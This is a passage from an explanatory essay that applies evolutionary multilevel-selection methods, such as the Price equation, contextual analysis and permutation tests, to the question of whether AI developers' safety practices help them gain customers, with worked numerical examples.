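Biologists call such collections pseudo-groups. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) gives the example of deer that benefit from running fast. If an observer divides the deer into arbitrary herds, herds with a higher average speed will do better, even though no deer benefits from having fast neighbours. An analyst could get the same result by sorting AI models by the first letter of their names. If safe models grow faster and happen to be more common in the first half of the alphabet, the covariance between safety and growth across the two halves is positive.

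### Separating a variant's trait from its developer's

Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed a remedy called contextual analysis. It is a regression, a statistical fit that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For AI developers it would be

g = β₀ + β₁z + β₂Z

where g is the multiplier for a variant's use, z is the variant's own trait value and Z is its developer's average. The coefficient β₂ measures how much the developer's average matters once we know what the variant itself is like. If it is zero, the analyst can explain growth without knowing who owns what.

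In the original example with A and B, safe variants multiply by 2.1 in A and 0.9 in B, while other variants multiply by 2.6 in A and 1.4 in B. Variants in the same company have the same Z, so comparing them isolates the effect of z, which is −0.5 in both companies. Safe variants in different companies have the same z, so comparing them isolates the effect of Z. Their multipliers differ by 1.2 when Z differs by 0.6, so β₂ is 2. Both effects match the coefficients in the growth rule. The same comparisons give +0.5 and 0 when the developer adds nothing.

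Since β₁ corresponds to −c and β₂ to b, the earlier formula for the change in the industry's average divides it into one part for each coefficient:

ḡΔz̄ = β₁V + β₂V_between

The between-developer term in the Price equation equals (β₁ + β₂)V_between/ḡ, so it mixes the two effects. The table compares the two methods, and its last column shows a case in which no developer can gain share.

| | Developer adds nothing | Original example | Every total fixed |
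|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule | 1 + 0.5z | 1 + 2Z − 0.5z | 1 + 0.5Z − 0.5z |
| Price: between-developer term | +0.036 | +0.077 | 0 |
| Price: within-developer selection term | +0.064 | −0.046 | −0.080 |
| Contextual: developer's average | 0 | +0.103 | +0.045 |
| Contextual: variant's own trait | +0.100 | −0.071 | −0.125 |
| Total change (terms rounded) | +0.100 | +0.031 | −0.080 |

*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used contextual analysis instead of the Price partition to study aggressive mating by males, because the partition can count a by-product of individual selection as selection between groups.

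Contextual analysis requires variants that differ within the same developer. The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, so every variant from a developer gets the same value, z and Z are identical, and no regression can separate their effects. Contextual analysis also requires many developers. With only two, β₂ reflects every difference between them, including price, brand and sales staff. We could recover +2 from A and B only because the invented companies were alike in everything except safety.

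### When every developer's total is fixed

Suppose each developer sells all the capacity its chips can provide, and all developers' capacity grows at the same rate. Users can still move between models within a developer, but no developer can gain share. If safe variants keep their disadvantage of 0.5, they multiply by 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, while the other variants multiply by 1.4 in A and 1.1 in B.

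The regression then gives a β₂ of +0.5. A safe variant grows faster in A than in B only because it competes with fewer fast-growing variants there for a fixed supply of chips. The coefficient looks like a reward for belonging to a safe developer, even though A's safety record hasn't won it any customers from B.

Goodnight explains in *Multilevel selection* (2005) that fixed totals always produce this pattern of equal and opposite individual and group effects. Goodnight interprets the pattern as group selection holding back individual selection. But Shelton and Michod note that many researchers see it as a flaw, because they think selection between groups requires some groups to do better than others.

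The pattern also occurs outside models. Goodnight reviews a field study of the wildflower *Impatiens capensis*, in which larger plants produced more of their closed, self-pollinating flowers, but plants with larger neighbours produced fewer. The two effects were roughly equal in size. Many plant species produce a constant yield per hectare over a wide range of planting densities, much as a data centre with a fixed number of chips can answer only a limited number of requests.

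Fixed totals also remove the advantage of variance between developers. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, points out that when a group's productivity is fixed, its members can't raise it through restraint, so competition within the group increases however similar the members are. Here b and c are both 0.5, so the condition bF > c would require F to exceed 1, which is impossible.

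An analyst should therefore find out whether developers are short of chips before interpreting either result. If they are, customers' preference for a safe developer may appear in higher prices or longer waiting lists instead of a larger share. If capacities grow at different rates, the between-developer term may mostly measure who obtained more chips.

The Price partition is better for finding out whether business moved to safer developers, and contextual analysis is better for finding out whether a variant benefits from having a safer developer. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, doubts that either method separates two independent processes. A group's long-run success consists of its members' success, so no one can change either while holding the other fixed. Bourrat therefore proposes a different partition of the Price equation.

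### Deploying a model outside its developer

Shelton and Michod take another approach, which they developed for green algae. Some of these algae live as single cells and others form colonies of nearly identical cells, so contextual analysis can't separate a cell's traits from its colony's. They instead ask how well a cell with the same traits would do alone. They call this its counterfactual fitness, Ω. If no variant changes its own trait value, the partition is

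Δz̄ = Cov(w − Ω, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

where w and Ω are both measured relative to the average actual growth. Cov(Ω, z) is the change that would have happened without groups, and the other term is the change that depends on them.

Suppose developer A uses a safety practice in all its models and developer B uses it in none. Their models start with equal use. Use of A's models then multiplies by 1.5 while use of B's stays the same, so the between-developer term is +0.10. Suppose also that, if the models had not belonged to these developers, use of A's would have multiplied by 1.3 and use of B's would still have stayed the same. Then +0.06 of the change would have happened anyway, and only +0.04 depends on the models belonging to these developers.

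Here "outside" would mean the same model with a different name, price, sales channel and set of servers. Blind tests, in which users choose between answers without knowing who made them, approximate this fairly well, although they measure preference and not growth. Open models that many companies host are another approximation, but customers usually know who trained them.

Developers apply some safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, banning offenders or running a separate filter on answers. Separating the model from its developer removes these safeguards, so it changes the trait as well as the setting. The counterfactual makes more sense for practices built into the model, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from training.

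A flour beetle experiment that Goodnight describes suggests a better comparison than simply taking a model out. Goodnight raised two species together and selected whole communities for population size or emigration. The selected communities came to differ, but the differences vanished when Goodnight separated the species. When each species was paired with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not. The differences in emigration therefore depended on having some partner species, while those in population size depended on the particular strain it came from.

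Researchers could similarly run every developer's model behind one standard interface, with the same price and external safeguards. If a model kept its advantage there, the advantage wouldn't depend on its own developer's system. If it lost the advantage, the developer's contribution would matter, but that contribution might be a famous name or a good sales team rather than anything related to safety.

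### Whether an identity can explain anything

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, and several co-authors have compared the Price equation to an old football joke. A player is asked how his team will win the next match and gives the true but uninformative answer that it will score more goals than the other side.

Gardner replies that it would teach a child learning the game something essential: what counts as winning. On this view, the equation defines selection but doesn't predict what selection will do. For AI developers, the equation defines what it means for competition between companies to raise average safety, but an analyst still has to find out why customers switched companies.

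In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Frank defended the equation by arguing that critics should distinguish the exact identity from the versions people use in applications, which always add assumptions or approximations. Van Veelen objects mainly to what people read into the equation's terms. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), he argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, except in certain simple models.

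In a 2025 demonstration, van Veelen simulated a population with trait values, p, from 0 to 1, in which the expected number of offspring was 1 + p². A straight-line fit gave a slope of 0.984, although the growth rule has no linear effect. The Price equation still held exactly. A fit that also included p² gave a linear effect of 0.040 and a squared effect of 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Each fitted model produces its own version of the Price equation. Every version is an identity, so the fact that it always holds is no reason to trust its coefficients.

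He treats a coefficient that changes with the make-up of the population as a warning sign. If the trait values in his example ran only from 0 to 0.5, the straight-line slope would be about 0.5 instead of 1. β₂ could change in the same way if customers ignored modest differences in safety but strongly rewarded the most careful developers. An estimate from an industry of careless developers would then be too low for an industry of careful ones.

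The published exchange between van Veelen and his reviewers was partly about whether users of the Price equation are doing statistics. One reviewer thought most of them were only describing a population or rearranging algebra, and that problems arose when they then made causal claims. Van Veelen answered that anyone who applies the equation to data without considering sample size isn't doing a serious empirical study.

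The algebraic use is easier to defend. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation inside an explicit model and uses it to show that average fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low. That conclusion depends on the model's rules, which a critic can examine.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, accepts that the partition is "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning". Frank shows that it follows from the product rule, which splits the change in a product into a part due to each factor. Economists use the same algebra to break down wage gaps between groups, and demographers use it for differences in mortality. The split has a causal meaning only if we also assume what would have happened if only one factor had changed.

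For Anthropic and OpenAI, the between-developer term of +0.18 is the effect of the shift in revenue only if revenue would have shifted the same way regardless of how their safety scores changed. This condition fails if OpenAI kept some customers because its score improved. The split between the two components also depends on which dates the weights come from, as the half-year calculation showed, and we can't tell from the data which version better describes the causes.

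Gardner's defence therefore justifies using the partition to describe where change happened, but van Veelen's objection applies when someone uses the terms to forecast or to recommend a policy.

### What a handful of developers can show

Even a perfectly measured between-developer term may partly reflect luck. For example, one developer might have grown because it signed a huge contract that could easily have gone to a rival. Gardner deals with chance in theory by replacing each unit's actual growth with its expected growth over all possible outcomes. We observe only one outcome, so we need to test whether the term reflects more than chance.

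The between-developer term is each developer's change in share times its starting score, summed over all developers. A permutation test keeps the changes in share fixed, shuffles the starting scores among the developers in every possible way, and recalculates the term each time. The p-value is the fraction of arrangements, including the actual one, that give a term at least as high as the observed value. With n developers there are n! arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/n!.

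| Developers | Arrangements | Smallest p-value | Smallest p-value, doubled to allow for either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.000003 | 0.000006 |

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the only possible results are +0.184 and −0.184. A coin toss would produce the observed sign half the time, so better data on the two companies couldn't make the result statistically significant.

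A test with five developers can meet the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at most six of the 120 arrangements, including the real one, give a result at least as high as the observed one. A p-value of 0.008 would require the safest developer to gain the most share, the next safest the next most, and so on down the list.

Yes-or-no traits allow fewer distinct arrangements. If just one of nine developers follows a practice, there are nine arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.11. If four of the nine follow it, there are 126 arrangements, and the minimum falls to 0.008.

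The test also assumes that each developer was equally likely to have any of the scores. This is doubtful for the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, because the three Chinese companies all have low scores and may grow at different rates from the others for reasons such as access to chips. An analyst could instead shuffle scores only within each country. With five American developers, three Chinese and one French, there would be 720 possible arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.0014.

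Adding years or model versions to the data helps less than it seems to, because Anthropic's score in one year is close to its score in the next. Five years of data on two companies are still mostly a comparison of two companies. Biologists can often observe far more groups. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025), for example, applied contextual analysis to social groups observed over 19 years.

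### Capability and product mix

A small p-value would make luck an unlikely explanation, but safer developers might still grow for reasons other than their safety practices. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, describes the equivalent problem in biology. A neutral or even slightly harmful gene can spread if its carriers happen to be in better condition for unrelated reasons. Gardner calls this a class effect and doesn't count it as natural selection.

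Product mix could produce a class effect among AI developers. Suppose two developers start with equal revenue and have safety scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The safer one gets 60% of its revenue from coding tools and the other gets 20%, with the rest from chatbots. At both companies, coding revenue then triples and chatbot revenue grows by half. Total revenue grows 2.4-fold at the safer developer and 1.8-fold at the other, so the between-developer term is +0.029, even though neither gained share in coding or chatbots.

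Gardner corrects for this by calculating the covariance separately in each class and then taking a weighted sum. Here the covariance is zero for both products, so the whole +0.029 comes from one developer having started with more business in the faster-growing market.

Capability is harder to adjust for because it can depend on both the number of chips a developer owns and its safety work. Comparing developers with similarly capable models can account for the advantage of owning more chips, but it could also hide part of the effect of safety work on growth, just as removing all growth in coding could. The analyst should therefore adjust for measures from before the safety decision, such as the number of chips a developer already had, and not for the capability of the resulting model.

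### Better designs

Staggered rules would help if some developers had earlier deadlines for adopting a practice for reasons unrelated to their growth. An analyst could compare how growth changed in the two groups after the first deadline. A law with a size threshold could create these groups, but large and small developers may grow at different rates anyway, so the best comparison would be between companies just above and just below the threshold.

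Market shares complicate this comparison because one company can gain share only if others lose it. If a rule moves five points of market share from A to B, the gap between them changes by ten points, so the analyst will estimate A's loss at twice its true size. Comparing the same developers' sales in a country that has the rule and a similar country that doesn't would reduce this problem.

A sudden incident can change what customers know about a developer's safety without immediately changing its products. To be useful, the incident must not also change contracts or government orders, as the Pentagon dispute did. Researchers could compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal in the month before the incident with those whose came up in the month after. The period has to be short because the developer may soon change its safeguards or cut its prices in response.

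Version-level panels follow many model versions over several periods. Giving each developer its own constant in the regression removes the effect of anything that is the same for all its versions, such as its brand. For A and B, the constants would be 2.6 and 1.4, and the effect of a version's own safety would again be −0.5. But the gap of 1.2 between the constants could come from A's average safety or from anything else that distinguishes the companies. To estimate β₂, the analyst would need developers whose average safety changed over time, and would have to assume that nothing else affecting their growth changed with it. The regression also needs to include each version's age and price, since a new version may be safer, cheaper and more capable than the one it replaces.

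An experiment could estimate both effects at once. Goodnight describes one that selected whole populations of the plant *Arabidopsis* for large leaves, small leaves or neither, and combined each option with the same three for individual plants, making nine treatments. A company that sells access to many developers' models could similarly give a random half of its customers a version with an extra safety check and the rest a version without it, then show a random half of each group the developer's safety record. Comparing use between customers with and without the check would estimate how much the check reduces use of the variant. Comparing those who saw the record with those who didn't would estimate how much of the developer's advantage comes from customers knowing its safety record.
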